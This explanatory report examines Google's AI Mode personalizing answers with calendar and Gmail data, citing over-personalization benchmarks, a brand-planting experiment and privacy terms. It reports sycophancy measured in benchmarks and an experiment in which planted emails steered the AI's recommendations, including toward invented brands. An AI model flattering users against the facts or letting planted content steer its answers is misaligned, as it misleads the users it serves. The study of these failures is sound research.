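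Letting AI Mode change the calendar without a specific request would be a bigger step, and the evidence for it is discouraging. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how well models could keep a user's timetable up to date by following simulated chats with friends and colleagues. GPT-5.1 got the entire timetable right in 26.7 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 made changes in more than 90 percent of the time steps that needed none. Cancellations were especially difficult because people often only hint at them, and about 23 percent of GPT-5.1's deletions were wrong.

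Deciding which commitments to keep requires knowing what the user cares about. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of clashing appointments for ten office workers and asked models which one to accept in each clash. With five events per clash, GPT-5 chose wrongly 35 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38 percent. Random guessing would be wrong 80 percent of the time, so the models had clearly picked up something about priorities. But they improved little over the simulated year, even though they were given the outcomes of up to 20 earlier decisions.

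## When personal information improves an answer and when it distorts it

Accurate personal information can improve one answer and make another worse. The details of a user's trip to Chicago in March help AI Mode recommend a coat. But if the same user asks how aircraft wings generate lift, opening with their flight to Chicago would make the answer worse.

Personalization is useful when a fact about the user changes what a good answer would be. The fact has to bear on the question and still be true, and the user has to be comfortable with its use. Over-personalization is the use of personal information that is irrelevant, out of date or unwelcome. (Mistaking someone else's taste for the user's is a slightly different error, because the information was never about the user, but it distorts the answer in much the same way.)

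Google justifies personalizing search by saying that people often don't state their preferences. Venkatachary wrote that someone who searches for "running shoes" usually wants particular brands and styles, not a list of bestsellers. That is probably true of most runners, but not of one whose usual brand has started giving them blisters. When the feature came to AI Mode, Robby Stein warned that it wouldn't always give the best answers, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Google offers users option to plug AI mode into their photos, email*.

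Whether a calendar entry helps depends on the question. In the dinner example, the 20:30 call rules out the tasting menu. If the same user asks which restaurants in the city have won awards, the call is irrelevant unless they want to eat at one tonight, which is often unclear from the wording. A safe answer would list the winners and add a sentence on which ones would fit this evening.

### The errors Google listed in January 2026

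Venkatachary's paper lists known errors in Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app, with examples but no frequencies. Similar errors are likely in AI Mode, which uses the same engine. The calendar cases in the table are illustrations, not reported errors.

| Error | Google's example | Calendar illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | A fan of coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. | A user with a weekly yoga class asks about a weekend in Lisbon and gets a list of yoga studios. |
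| Confusing one person's tastes with another's | The user bought concert tickets for a brother, and the model concludes that the user likes heavy metal. | A parent's calendar lists a child's violin lesson, and the model takes the violin for the parent's hobby. |
| Mixed-up timelines | The model treats an application deadline as past when it is still ahead. | An entry this March reads "Book flights for June", and the model plans around a trip in March. |
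| Missed life changes | The model suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner. | A yearly "Anniversary" entry keeps repeating after a divorce. |
| Treating a record as a completed act | The user returned a book, and the model recommends the sequel. | A canceled trip to Rome is still listed, and the model suggests restaurants there. |
| Overlooked corrections | The user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later the model suggests a steakhouse. | The user says they have left a Thursday running club, but the repeating entry remains and the model keeps Thursdays free for it. |

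Tunnel vision is hard to fix because the inference behind it is often nearly right. In another of Google's examples, someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and the model considers only running socks. That guess is good if the marathon is in ten days, but if it is in eight months and the person has just started an office job, they may well mean ordinary socks. A model that offers both kinds, and gives the marathon as a reason for the running socks, does little harm in either case.

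Calendars make it especially easy to mistake one person's activities for another's. An inbox mostly holds messages to its owner, whereas a parent's calendar may be full of other family members' activities. The entries are also terse. A parent who types "Violin, 16:00" for a child's lesson leaves out the child's name because they already know whose lesson it is. That entry can be good evidence of when the parent is busy, since somebody has to drive the child there, but it is poor evidence of the parent's interests.

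Search should get timelines right more often with a calendar than with an inbox. An email may mention a deadline anywhere in its text, but a calendar event has a start time in a separate field, which a program can compare with today's date. Search can still confuse dates when the event's title or description mentions a second one, as in the note about flights for June.

A calendar entry is weaker evidence that something happened than a receipt, which at least shows that someone paid. Many entries record intentions, and an entry for a gym session stays the same if the user skips it. If a cancelled trip to Rome is still on the calendar, an email from the airline could reveal the cancellation, but only if the user has also connected Gmail and the model retrieves the email and gives it more weight than the calendar. Repeating entries stay until someone deletes them, and a user going through a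 divorce probably won't think to delete the wedding anniversary right away.

Google's list also includes incomplete information. A user who asks for a summary of last month's activities may get only a fraction of them. This could be a serious problem for a calendar because Google excludes work accounts. Someone whose meetings are all in an employer's account could connect a personal calendar that shows a free Tuesday, and AI Mode would have no sign that anything was missing. The list also includes misread relationships, such as labeling a sibling as a friend. An entry like "Dinner with Alex" doesn't show who Alex is.

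Users can correct the model in a prompt, as in Venkatachary's example, "remember that I don't eat meat". The model sometimes misses such corrections, more often when the prompt is ambiguous. The steak example is ambiguous because a person who doesn't "usually" eat steak might still want to go to a steakhouse on a birthday. According to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026), Google said in November 2026 that a "Personalization" icon below any tailored response would soon show the context AI Mode had used, and that users could reply with a correction such as "I'm no longer a vegetarian". The icon should help people trace an odd answer to its cause, but it will help less when the answer looks reasonable, as a list of vegetarian restaurants does.

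Editing the entry is probably the surest way to correct what AI Mode takes from a calendar. If a user tells AI Mode that they have left a running club but doesn't delete the club's recurring Thursday entry, the model has to choose between two conflicting sources.

### How often models over-personalize in tests

Two benchmarks published in 2026 measure over-personalization. Both tested a Gemini model with simulated users, but neither tested AI Mode or used Google's Personal Intelligence engine.

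Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 1,700 questions around 20 users, whose long conversations came from an existing dataset. They tested six models, each on its own and with four memory systems, which are programs that store facts from earlier conversations and pass some of them to the model along with a new question. The questions look for three kinds of over-personalization:

- Irrelevance means bringing in personal facts when the question doesn't call for them. In one case, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS.
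- Sycophancy means siding with the user against the facts. The model might accept a false statement, take the user's part in a moral dilemma or confirm a memory that it has no record of.
- Repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions because the model keeps returning to the same few facts.

Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means less over-personalization. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.6 without memory. With the simplest memory system, which just searches past conversations, it scored 52.1, and with a more elaborate one called MemU it scored 33.1. The relative drop with MemU, calculated from the unrounded scores, is:

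(70.55 − 33.05) / 70.55 = 53.2 percent

The drops ranged from 26.2 to 61.1 percent across all the models and memory systems. Part of this was inevitable, because a model that has no information about the user's cooking can't mention it in an answer about HTTPS. Gemini's score of 99.6 without memory on completely unrelated questions was therefore close to guaranteed. The sycophancy results are more informative, because a model without memory can also agree with a false statement. On those questions, Gemini's score fell from 88.6 without memory to 55.8 with MemU.

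In the explanation Hu and colleagues call "memory hijacking", the memory systems retrieve something even when nothing they have stored is relevant, and the models then give the retrieved text too much weight. They measured attention, the weights a model assigns to parts of its input while it writes. After adjusting for length, they found that the models gave the memories on average more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is an imperfect guide to what determines an answer, but this finding is consistent with the scores.

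A stricter search would solve only part of the problem. Some of the benchmark's questions look personal but aren't, and the memories retrieved for these questions are similar to them in meaning. With calendar data, the same problem might arise when someone with a dentist appointment on Thursday asks how long a root canal takes. The appointment closely matches the question, but the person may only want to know the usual length, perhaps for a friend. An answer that assumes they are having a root canal on Thursday could be wrong and alarming.

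Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing the memories before the model answers. The stronger methods improved the over-personalization score by up to 20 percent, but lowered scores by up to 8.5 percent on a separate test of whether the model remembers what it should. The methods that left memory intact gained at most 6.7 percent. There seems to be a trade-off, although a worse memory doesn't automatically make a model more restrained. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called Mem0 did worse than the simple search on both tests.

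The questions in OP-Bench are synthetic and in English, with no follow-ups, and language models did most of the scoring. The models it tested are well behind current ones. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) used newer models and, more usefully here, included a calendar. Its 200 simulated users were built from more than a million anonymized social media interactions. Each user has data from six sources: Instagram, Facebook, Threads, a chatbot, an AI companion and a calendar that mixes routine activities with plans linked to the user's interests.

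The benchmark covers much more than over-personalization, including feed recommendations, replies to friends and unprompted alerts. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight configurations, and overall scores ranged from 47.7 to 53.7 out of 100.

One task tests whether a model stops using a short-term interest after it has expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 25.7 percent of cases when it had a written summary of the user, and in 51.4 percent when it had individual facts retrieved by Mem0. In typical failures, the answer centered on a cruise or Spanish practice that no longer concerned the user. A retrieved fact can match the question's topic and still be months out of date. Calendar data might help because it records when an event such as a cruise ends.

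Old information is often still useful, though. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 sustained interests over a month of activity and found that users kept returning to 77 percent of them, while 13 percent faded. A model that discarded everything more than a week old would avoid some embarrassing answers, but it would also lose a lot of information that was still true.

The tests of restraint cover questions where the model should leave personal information out because it is irrelevant or inappropriate to raise. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for help buying a car, and the assistant lectures them about concentrating on an upcoming presentation. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 57 on these tests when it had the user's whole history in its context window, and about 70 when it had a summary. GPT-5.5 scored about 75 with the full history and 71 with the summary. The difference was largest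 for sensitive events such as a divorce or an operation. In these cases, Gemini leaked private information 36.6 percent of the time with the full history, compared with 6.5 percent with the summary.

This result is compatible with OP-Bench, where adding memory made every model worse, because the two papers use different baselines. OP-Bench compares a model that has personal information with one that has none. Jiang and colleagues compare two ways of supplying the same information, and find that the better way depends on the model. Gemini appeared to use a summary as background but mention raw posts in its answers. When Jiang and colleagues added 40 sensitive posts back alongside the summary, Gemini's score fell by 5.5 points, while 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference.

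That matters for context packing, which also involves choosing and condensing personal data. A method that works well with one model could cause more over-personalization with the next, and Google has replaced AI Mode's default model since it described the technique.

The models did worst at catching mistakes, which a good calendar assistant ought to do. In the paper's example, the calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York, but the user is asking about a train to Newark in New Jersey. The agent should warn the user if there is a real problem and otherwise stay silent. All eight configurations scored between 8 and 13 percent. AI Mode usually has an easier job because the user asks it a question, whereas the agent in this task had to find the problem without being told what to look for. Still, the low scores on both restraint and warnings suggest that the models struggle to judge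 which facts matter, so using less personal information wouldn't fix the problem.

### An experiment with planted brands in AI Mode

The most direct evidence about AI Mode comes from iPullRank, a search marketing agency. In *Your Inbox Might Be the Next AI Search Signal*, Sussman, Tandoh and Dombrowski (2026) tested whether brand names planted in a person's Gmail and Google Photos would appear in AI Mode's recommendations. The experiment ran from 30 March to 15 April 2026.

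They used three Google accounts. The control was a new account without Personal Intelligence. The second was also new, but they connected it to Personal Intelligence and planted the brands there. The third was Sussman's own account, with years of real history. They asked for recommendations in eight categories: coffee machines, streaming services, banks, SEO agencies (firms that help websites rank in search), hoodies, running shoes, smartphones and productivity tools. Each category had six types of prompt, from "What are the best" to "If you had to recommend 3".

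For each category, the researchers chose a real brand to plant in an email, another to plant in a photo, and an invented one to plant in an email. For running shoes, these were Salomon, Enko and the fictional Velstride. The emails were short recommendations that gave a reason for choosing the brand. The researchers entered the prompts by hand and collected 1,922 responses.

Before the planting, the brands appeared in 23.9 percent of responses in the connected account and 21.9 percent in the control. Afterwards, the figure was 66.8 percent in the connected account and 18.9 percent in the control. Sussman and colleagues compared the two changes, a method called difference-in-differences. The control shows how much the answers would have shifted anyway, for example because Google updated the model or new reviews appeared online:

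- Change in the connected account: 66.8 − 23.9 = 42.9 points
- Change in the control account: 18.9 − 21.9 = −3.0 points
- Estimated effect: 42.9 − (−3.0) = 42.9 + 3.0 = 45.9 points

This is the 46-point increase Sussman and colleagues report. In the connected account, the share of responses with a planted brand among the first three recommendations also rose, from 4.5 to 24.9 percent.

Brands from emails appeared in 53.6 percent of responses and brands from photos in 10.5 percent. (The total of 66.8 percent is higher than either, presumably because it counts responses containing any planted brand.) Sussman and colleagues conclude that Gmail was by far the stronger signal, which is plausible because an email can state a recommendation, unlike a photo of a shoe. But they planted different brands in each source, which confounds the comparison. Salomon, planted in emails, is a better-known maker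 of running shoes than Enko, planted in photos, so it might have appeared more often than Enko even if it had been in the photos. Swapping the brands between emails and photos in half the accounts would have separated the effect of the source from that of the brand.

The invented brands appeared in 35.7 percent of the relevant responses, compared with 55.8 percent for real brands planted in emails. A real brand may appear because of the email, its reputation on the web or both, but an invented brand has no reputation, so its appearance almost certainly comes from the email. The invented brands also show most clearly how personal data can distort an answer. Telling a user that a friend's email recommends HarborTrust, an invented bank, gives them information about their inbox, but if AI Mode lists HarborTrust among the safest banks, it is recommending a bank that doesn't exist.

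The real brands are harder to judge. A person who has received an enthusiastic email about a Ratio coffee machine might be pleased to see it in a list of suggestions, but less so if they had asked which machines were best and the email had pushed a better one off the list. Sussman and colleagues measured whether the brands appeared but did not assess the quality of the answers.

Prompts that asked for three recommendations often produced the largest increases in how often planted brands appeared. Questions about the "best right now" had less consistent effects. Results for coffee machines, hoodies, running shoes and smartphones changed more than those for banks, streaming services, productivity tools and SEO agencies. One planted brand, the streaming service Philo, appeared less often than before.

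AI Mode also kept using the web. Other brands' websites made up about 49 percent of the sources, according to Search Engine Journal's *Gmail Content Shows Brand Visibility Boost In AI Mode*, and the share of brand mentions without a citation fell after the email was planted. The email apparently helped a brand get into the answer, and AI Mode then found web pages to support it. This could make a personalized recommendation look independent to the user.

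In Sussman's own account, brands from his real life appeared more often than in the control. Planted brands often did better than the same brands did with years of ordinary history, perhaps because the planted emails were recent and consistent. A real inbox is messier, with old purchases, gifts and unread newsletters, so 46 points is probably closer to the upper end of email's effect than to a typical result.

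The study's main weakness is that it had only one account per condition. The 1,922 responses make the averages within each account fairly precise, but they can't show how much two connected accounts would differ. The study also lasted only 17 days, too short to tell whether the effect fades. iPullRank sells search marketing, so it benefits from a finding that brands need a new kind of visibility. A 46-point change is still hard to dismiss, particularly since the two new accounts started only 2 points apart, but the exact number is unreliable for other users. The study didn't test Calendar, which iPullRank mentions only as something to try later if Google supported it.

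### Does a query still have a single results page?

Search marketers have drawn the broad conclusion that people who enter the same query may get different answers. Search Engine World's *Google Expands Personal Intelligence in Search* contrasts the new answers with "showing the same result set to everyone", and Sussman and colleagues write that "One prompt does not equal one universal answer." Montti (2026) suggests in *Google's Expansion Of Personal Intelligence Will Change SEO* that search marketing may change fundamentally. An agency that checks a client's ranking from one clean account may be measuring something that few customers see.

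The claim is largely right about AI Mode for people who have connected their data, but it wrongly implies that everyone used to see the same page. Results already varied with location, device and search history, as Sussman and colleagues acknowledge, and Google was showing people information from their own Gmail in 2013. A personalized answer also doesn't have to be completely different. After the planting, a third of the responses in the connected account still contained none of the planted brands.

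People can also get a less personal answer by using a temporary thread in AI Mode. Google introduced these threads on 17 November 2026, and its *Temporary threads are now available in AI Mode in Search* (2026) presents them as a way to avoid personalization. According to Keverenge's *Google AI Mode gets temporary threads for searches you don't want saved* (2026), they don't draw on past preferences or influence later answers. But people won't think to check an answer this way unless they suspect it is personalized.

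Personalization is spreading beyond connected apps. Newsroom America reports that AI Overviews, like AI Mode, will reflect a user's recent searches, so that someone planning a trip can continue in a new thread. This makes the marketers' claim more plausible for ordinary search results than it was in the spring.

A calendar can change an answer without changing any judgment about quality. Suppose AI Mode would normally recommend, in order, a tasting-menu restaurant, a ramen bar, a bistro, a seafood place 35 minutes away and a pizzeria. If the user has a call at 20:30, the tasting-menu restaurant and the seafood place are ruled out, and the other three stay in their original order. An email praising the pizzeria might instead move it to the top, which would change AI Mode's recommendation rather than which restaurants fit the user's schedule.

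The user can check the first kind of change more easily. They know about the call, and if they say "ignore the call", the full list should come back. But they may not know that an email from last spring put the pizzeria first. The difference also matters to businesses. The tasting-menu restaurant lost a customer for tonight because its two-hour dinner didn't fit the user's schedule, and marketing could not have changed that.

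Calendar will improve some answers and distort others. An entry such as "Sushi with Anna" can indicate the user's tastes as well as their schedule, which Gmail can also show through a flight confirmation. A fair test of Calendar therefore has to measure both improvement and distortion.

### How to measure Calendar's effect

Such a test could use 60 new US accounts with Calendar connected and Gmail and Photos left out. Each account would first ask AI Mode a fixed set of questions. The researchers would then randomly assign the accounts to three groups of 20 and add different entries to their calendars:

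- The first group gets a call at the office at 20:30 tonight.
- The second group gets the same call on a different evening.
- The third group gets several past sushi dinners and nothing tonight.

Testers would then ask the same questions again from all the accounts, at the same time and from the same area, because free tables and opening hours change. The answer to "Where should I have dinner near the office tonight?" should depend on the call. The answer to "What are the best restaurants in this city?" probably shouldn't, and the answer to "How does HTTPS work?" certainly shouldn't. Repeating each question several times would show how much the answers vary by chance.

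To measure the effect on fit, people who don't know which group an account belongs to would check whether each suggested restaurant leaves enough time for the journey and the meal. Suppose the share that fits tonight's gap rises from 50 to 80 percent in the first group and from 50 to 55 percent in the second. The estimated effect of the call's timing is:

(80 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 25 points

The second group is a better control than an empty calendar because its entry has the same wording. If both groups changed equally, AI Mode would be reacting to the presence of a call rather than its timing.

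To measure the effect on recommendations, the researchers would look only at restaurants that fit everyone's evening. If the call affects only time, these should appear in roughly the same order in the first two groups. More sushi restaurants in the third group would show that AI Mode also uses the calendar to infer taste. Any mention of sushi in the answer about HTTPS would clearly be over-personalization.

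The sample is 60 accounts, however many responses the researchers collect, because answers within one account aren't independent. Suppose the change in fit varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 accounts per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is:

√(20²/20 + 20²/20) = √40 ≈ 6.3 points

A difference of 25 points would then stand out, while one below about 12 could easily be chance. This calculation isn't possible for the iPullRank study because it used only one account per condition, so we can't measure how much accounts vary.

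Disconnecting Calendar in some accounts and leaving everything else unchanged would isolate the calendar's effect better than using temporary threads as a baseline. Temporary threads leave out the user's earlier preferences as well as the calendar, so a difference in the answers could come from something other than the calendar.

The researchers could use the same accounts to test for some of the errors on Google's list. They could delete the 20:30 call and see how soon AI Mode suggests the tasting-menu restaurant again. They could also add a child's violin lesson at 16:00 on Saturday and ask for weekend ideas. AI Mode should keep that hour free without suggesting a violin recital.

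## What users agree to when they connect a calendar

The user in the dinner example connects a calendar so that AI Mode will take the 20:30 call into account. The connection also lets Google share calendar data among its Search services, train models on what AI Mode draws from the calendar, and show some of that material to human reviewers. Since October 2026, Google's privacy policy has also allowed it to use some connected data for advertising.

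Google sets out most of these terms on its help page about connecting apps to Search. The April 2026 version of that page predates the Calendar launch. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by the Taiwanese online community anoni.net, describes the page as it was on 1 November. By then Google had added more countries and an answer about ads, but the terms on training and human review were much the same.

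### One connection, four permissions

| Permission | Google's terms in April 2026 | Separate off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Using data for an answer | AI Mode may draw on connected apps to tailor its responses. | This is the connection itself. |
| Sharing it among Google services | All Search services may access the connected apps. | None described |
| Training models on it | Google may train on summaries, excerpts and inferences, but not directly on the inbox or calendar. | None described |
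| Showing it to human reviewers | Reviewers see a subset of the data that AI Mode processes. | None described |

Connecting an app is optional, and AI Mode works without it, but users who connect one seem to grant all four permissions together. Google's April help page includes a question about keeping connected data out of training, and Google answers that people can leave their apps unconnected and can delete their saved history. Google also asks people not to connect apps with confidential information they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Taken literally, that rules out most calendars, because they tend to contain confidential entries such as doctor's appointments.

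The sharing permission covers more than AI Mode. In April it also covered the rest of Search, Discover (a feed of recommended articles), Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Permission to access a calendar doesn't mean that each service uses it, and a calendar has no obvious use in Translate. But there is no documented way for users to limit calendar access to AI Mode.

A calendar event shared with Search can also fall under different terms there than in Calendar. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* sets out privacy commitments for Workspace apps such as Calendar. If someone with a personal account shares Workspace data with Search services, Google processes it under those services' terms and may train models on it.

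Gmail also has a relevant setting. Google split its control for Workspace "smart features" in two, and one of the new settings covers smart features in other Google products. In April, Google told users to turn this setting on for more personalized Search responses. The Gemini app can't connect to Workspace when it is off, but it is unclear whether the same is true of AI Mode. Disconnecting Workspace is therefore a surer way to keep a calendar out of Search than turning this setting off.

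### Training and human review

When AI Mode answers a question about tonight, the relevant calendar entries are in its context window, and the model stays the same. Training, by contrast, adjusts the model's internal numbers, which changes how it responds to later users.

Google promised in April that Search services would not train generative models directly on Gmail, Drive, Calendar or other Workspace apps. Google does train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that AI Mode uses to answer a question, along with the question, the response and information about how the model produced it. Under this wording, a calendar entry that AI Mode never uses to answer a question should not be used for training. But if Google moves to the "continuous stream of context" that Venkatachary described, far more of a calendar could pass through the model, and the promise would keep less of it out of training.

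In its March announcement, Google gave prompts and responses as examples of the "limited info" it trains on, but didn't mention excerpts from emails. Help Net Security's article on the January launch, *Google ties AI Search to Gmail and Photos, raising new privacy questions*, was similarly brief. Neither account is false, but a user would have to find the help page to learn that a passage from their inbox could become training data.

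Adding events probably gives Google another way to train on their details. If a user types "Add therapy with Dr. Lee, Thursdays at 17:00", the details are in the prompt. Google trains on prompts, so it could use those details without taking anything from the calendar.

Human reviewers check whether AI Mode's responses are inaccurate, harmful or low-quality, and suggest better ones. In the dinner example, a reviewer might see that AI Mode recommended a two-hour tasting menu before a 20:30 call. The reviewer has to know about the call to recognize the mistake, so Google can't remove all personal data first. The April help page gives no figure for the share of conversations that people review.

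Google says it takes steps such as disconnecting an interaction from the user's account and reducing the personal information in it before trained service providers review it. Google says it also reduces personal information before using interactions for training. Both commitments have an exception for dealing with abuse or harm.

"Reducing" does not mean removing. Suppose an interaction contains the entries "Choir, St. Mark's" and "Chemotherapy, Tuesday". Another member of the choir could work out whose they are even with no name or account attached. A reviewer is unlikely to sing in the same choir, so the practical risk is small, but the material is still not anonymous.

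In April, Google said that reviewers don't view media from a user's Photos library, except in cases of abuse and harm or when the user submits feedback. They do see summaries, inferences, and media that AI generated from the library. Google made no such promise about the text of emails and files, and a calendar is almost entirely text.

### When the summary is the whole entry

Google's promise not to train directly on an inbox protects long emails more than short ones because, as Google warns, the "summary" of a short email may be the whole email.

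Google hasn't explained how this applies to calendar entries, but they are usually short, so the warning probably matters more for them. Suppose AI Mode takes an excerpt of 60 tokens from an email of 500 tokens and another from a calendar entry of 60 tokens:

- Email: 60 / 500 = 12 percent
- Calendar entry: 60 / 60 = 100 percent

An excerpt leaves out most of an email but includes all of a short calendar entry such as "Oncology, Thursday 9:00". That entry can't be much shorter and still help someone plan a morning. Google could pass on only "busy from 9:00", which would be enough for many scheduling questions, but it has not said that it does this.

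Longer entries can be sensitive in other ways, because people paste door codes, agendas and guest lists into descriptions. An excerpt might leave these out, so the distinction between a calendar and excerpts from it can protect such details, but it doesn't protect the brief entries that fill most calendars.

### What disconnecting leaves behind

Disconnecting an app stops future access, but AI Mode's responses are saved in the user's Search Services History, a record of activity in Search and related services. In April, Google said that disconnecting an app or deleting data in it doesn't remove anything from this history, and that it can still use the history to improve products, including by training models.

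A user who deletes a therapy appointment from the calendar may still have it in a saved answer. Shah (2026) reports in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* that when someone disconnects Workspace or Photos, Google displays a warning about data it has already collected. To remove that data, the user has to delete it from the history separately. Google doesn't promise on the help page that deleting data removes it from a model it has already trained.

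Removing information from the Gemini app takes a similar two steps. In March, Google told Gemini users to delete every chat that contained the information and to disconnect the app it came from. If they did only one of these, Gemini might still find the information in the other place. Google also warned that deleting or changing something in a connected app might take days to affect Gemini's answers.

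Temporary threads don't use personalization, so they don't seem to give users a way to get an answer that accounts for the 20:30 call without leaving a record of it.

### Whether earlier consent covered Calendar

Robby Stein announced Calendar as a new connection, but the settings group it with Gmail under "Google Workspace". This makes it unclear what people who had already connected Workspace agreed to.

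Google's January announcement named only Gmail and Photos, so someone who relied on it had no reason to think about their calendar. By April, anyone who read the help page before connecting Workspace would have seen the connection described as "starting with Gmail, and later including others like Calendar and Drive".

Some evidence suggests that Google extended the existing connection. Li wrote in July, in *Google AI Mode adds more Connected Apps, including YouTube Music*, that the Workspace integration had "added support" for Calendar and Drive. Li was probably early about Drive, since anoni.net did not find it among the available apps on 1 November, and later that month Stein announced that it was still to come. Instructions for disconnecting also suggest an extended connection. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, and Shah both describe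 one control for Google Workspace and one for Google Photos, with none for Gmail alone.

If there are no other options, a person can't share a calendar without also sharing an inbox. The articles concern Gmail and Photos, so they may have omitted a separate Calendar setting. A single Workspace button would complicate the experiment proposed earlier, because the researchers would need accounts with empty inboxes to isolate the calendar's effect.

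None of this shows whether existing users saw a new prompt in July. Google could have asked them again, notified them, or started reading their calendars without doing either. In a comparable case, when Personal Intelligence came to the Gemini app, Google reset earlier Workspace and Photos connections, and users had to reconnect them. That was inconvenient, but it meant Google didn't use old permissions for a new purpose without asking.

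Reading a calendar without a new permission prompt raises a harder problem than adding events without one. Permission to "access" Workspace doesn't clearly include permission to add events, but a user who tells AI Mode to add a dinner consents to that change at the time. Reading doesn't require such an instruction, because AI Mode determines when a question calls for the calendar. Someone who connected Gmail in the spring could ask in August about restaurants and get an answer based on appointments they never knowingly shared.

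### People named in an event

Calendars also contain information about people who have no say in whether the calendar is connected. Suppose Priya sends a friend an invitation titled "Lunch before my surgery". If the friend has connected a calendar to AI Mode, Google can process information about Priya's health under a setting in the friend's account.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain what may be wrong here. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to consult a specialist, but not to tell the patient's employer. If the employer learned of the illness, that would violate the patient's privacy even though the patient hadn't kept it secret.

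Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Priya is both the sender and the subject of the invitation, the friend is the recipient, and the information concerns health. Under the terms of friendship, the friend may plan around the surgery and perhaps mention it to a partner, but shouldn't announce it to strangers.

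The four permissions fare differently by this standard:

- If AI Mode suggests a quiet café near the hospital, the information still serves the lunch for which Priya provided it. This is close to asking a human assistant to book a table.
- If Maps uses the invitation to show the way to the café, that also seems fine. If Shopping uses it to recommend a gift the friend never asked about, the purpose has started to drift.
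- If Google trains a model on the title, Priya's surgery helps to improve a product for everyone, which has nothing to do with the friendship.
- If a reviewer reads it, a stranger learns about the surgery, though probably without Priya's name.

One objection is that Priya gave up control by sending the invitation, since the friend could have shown it to anyone and Google was already storing it. This is a good argument for letting AI Mode use the invitation to answer the friend's question, but a weaker one for training and review, because letting friends use what we tell them doesn't normally mean letting the companies that carry the message use it too.

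Contextual integrity can also seem too conservative, since almost any new technology disturbs existing norms. But Nissenbaum argues that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the values and purposes of its setting better than the old one did. Help with planning a lunch might pass that test, and in ten years people may expect software to read every invitation they send. Better models also benefit other users, but providing that benefit isn't a purpose of friendship.

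Asking every guest for permission would be impractical. Google could instead exclude guests' names and the wording of their invitations from training and review, while still using them to answer the calendar owner's questions. Google's general steps to reduce personal information may do part of this, but it hasn't described any specific protection for guests.

Google's systems can draw conclusions about other people. In March, Google advertised the Gemini app's version of Personal Intelligence as offering insights about "your relationships, and people in your world". Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* describes a test by David Pierce of The Verge, who gave a Google agent called Spark access to Gmail. Spark identified the dietary preferences of Pierce's wife, the exact ages of their two children and the names of the whole family. Spark is a different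 product and the test used email, but a family calendar would contain much of the same information.

Employers have a similar problem. Google excludes work accounts from these connections, but a colleague can still send a meeting invitation to someone's personal address. The title and agenda would then be in a calendar that person can connect, regardless of the employer's rules.

### Google's case

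Google's main defense is that users choose what to connect. Venkatachary wrote in January that connections in the Gemini app are off by default and that people can select which services to link. Google has also described the connections in AI Mode as opt-in from the start. That is importantly different from a feature that reads calendars unless people object. But the defense doesn't help Priya, and it is less persuasive for anyone whose Workspace connection expanded to include Calendar.

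Google also argues that it already holds the data, so people who use Google Calendar can get personalized answers without sending their appointments to another company that could leak them. Venkatachary adds that Google encrypts the data in storage and in transit between its systems. These are good answers to worries about outsiders, but storing an appointment so that its owner can look it up is a different use from training a model on it, even when one company does both.

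Venkatachary wrote that the model "aims to avoid" making proactive assumptions about sensitive subjects such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. For example, when a user asks about dinner, it shouldn't speculate about why they have an oncology appointment. This safeguard covers what the model brings up, but it doesn't keep health entries out of the model's context window, the training data or human review.

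It is also hard to say what counts as an assumption when the information comes from a calendar. "You're free after your oncology appointment at 9:00" only repeats the entry, but a user reading the answer aloud to colleagues might prefer "You're free after 10:00", which doesn't reveal the appointment.

### Advertising

In 2017, after years of criticism and lawsuits, Google stopped scanning Gmail messages to personalize ads, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole for using your Gmail* (2026). Its privacy policy then promised not to show personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. In March 2026, Google said it would not show ads in AI Mode for now to people who had connected their apps, but that it expected to do so later.

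In mid-2026 Google spokesperson Allie Bodack told Fast Company Middle East that Google was not using Gmail data to target ads, in AI Mode or in ordinary searches. The article pointed out that her statement described current practice and did not rule out a change. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it unacceptable that users had to depend on a journalist's question to learn how their emails might relate to ads.

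Google changed the policy on 16 October. The promise about Drive, Gmail and Photos now has an exception for people who "choose to make data from these services available" to Google services with personalized ads. According to anoni.net, Google also added a sentence saying that Search may personalize content, including ads, by processing some of the data people let it access. TechSpot reported that Google had also begun testing ads in AI Mode for people with Personal Intelligence turned on.

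Google told Ars Technica that connecting apps is entirely opt-in and that ads will not be based directly on a user's inbox or photo library. The word "directly" leaves room for indirect use, as it does for training. According to anoni.net, by 1 November the help page stated that Search may draw on summaries, excerpts and inferences from connected apps, and that "That same info may be used to show you ads". A hotel reservation could therefore influence an ad once AI Mode has used it in an answer.

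Google still doesn't give advertisers access to the inbox or photo library, and it doesn't personalize ads by sensitive categories such as health, religion, race or sexual orientation. The rule on sensitive categories could be hard to apply to a calendar, because an entry such as "Wig fitting" could be about a play or cancer treatment.

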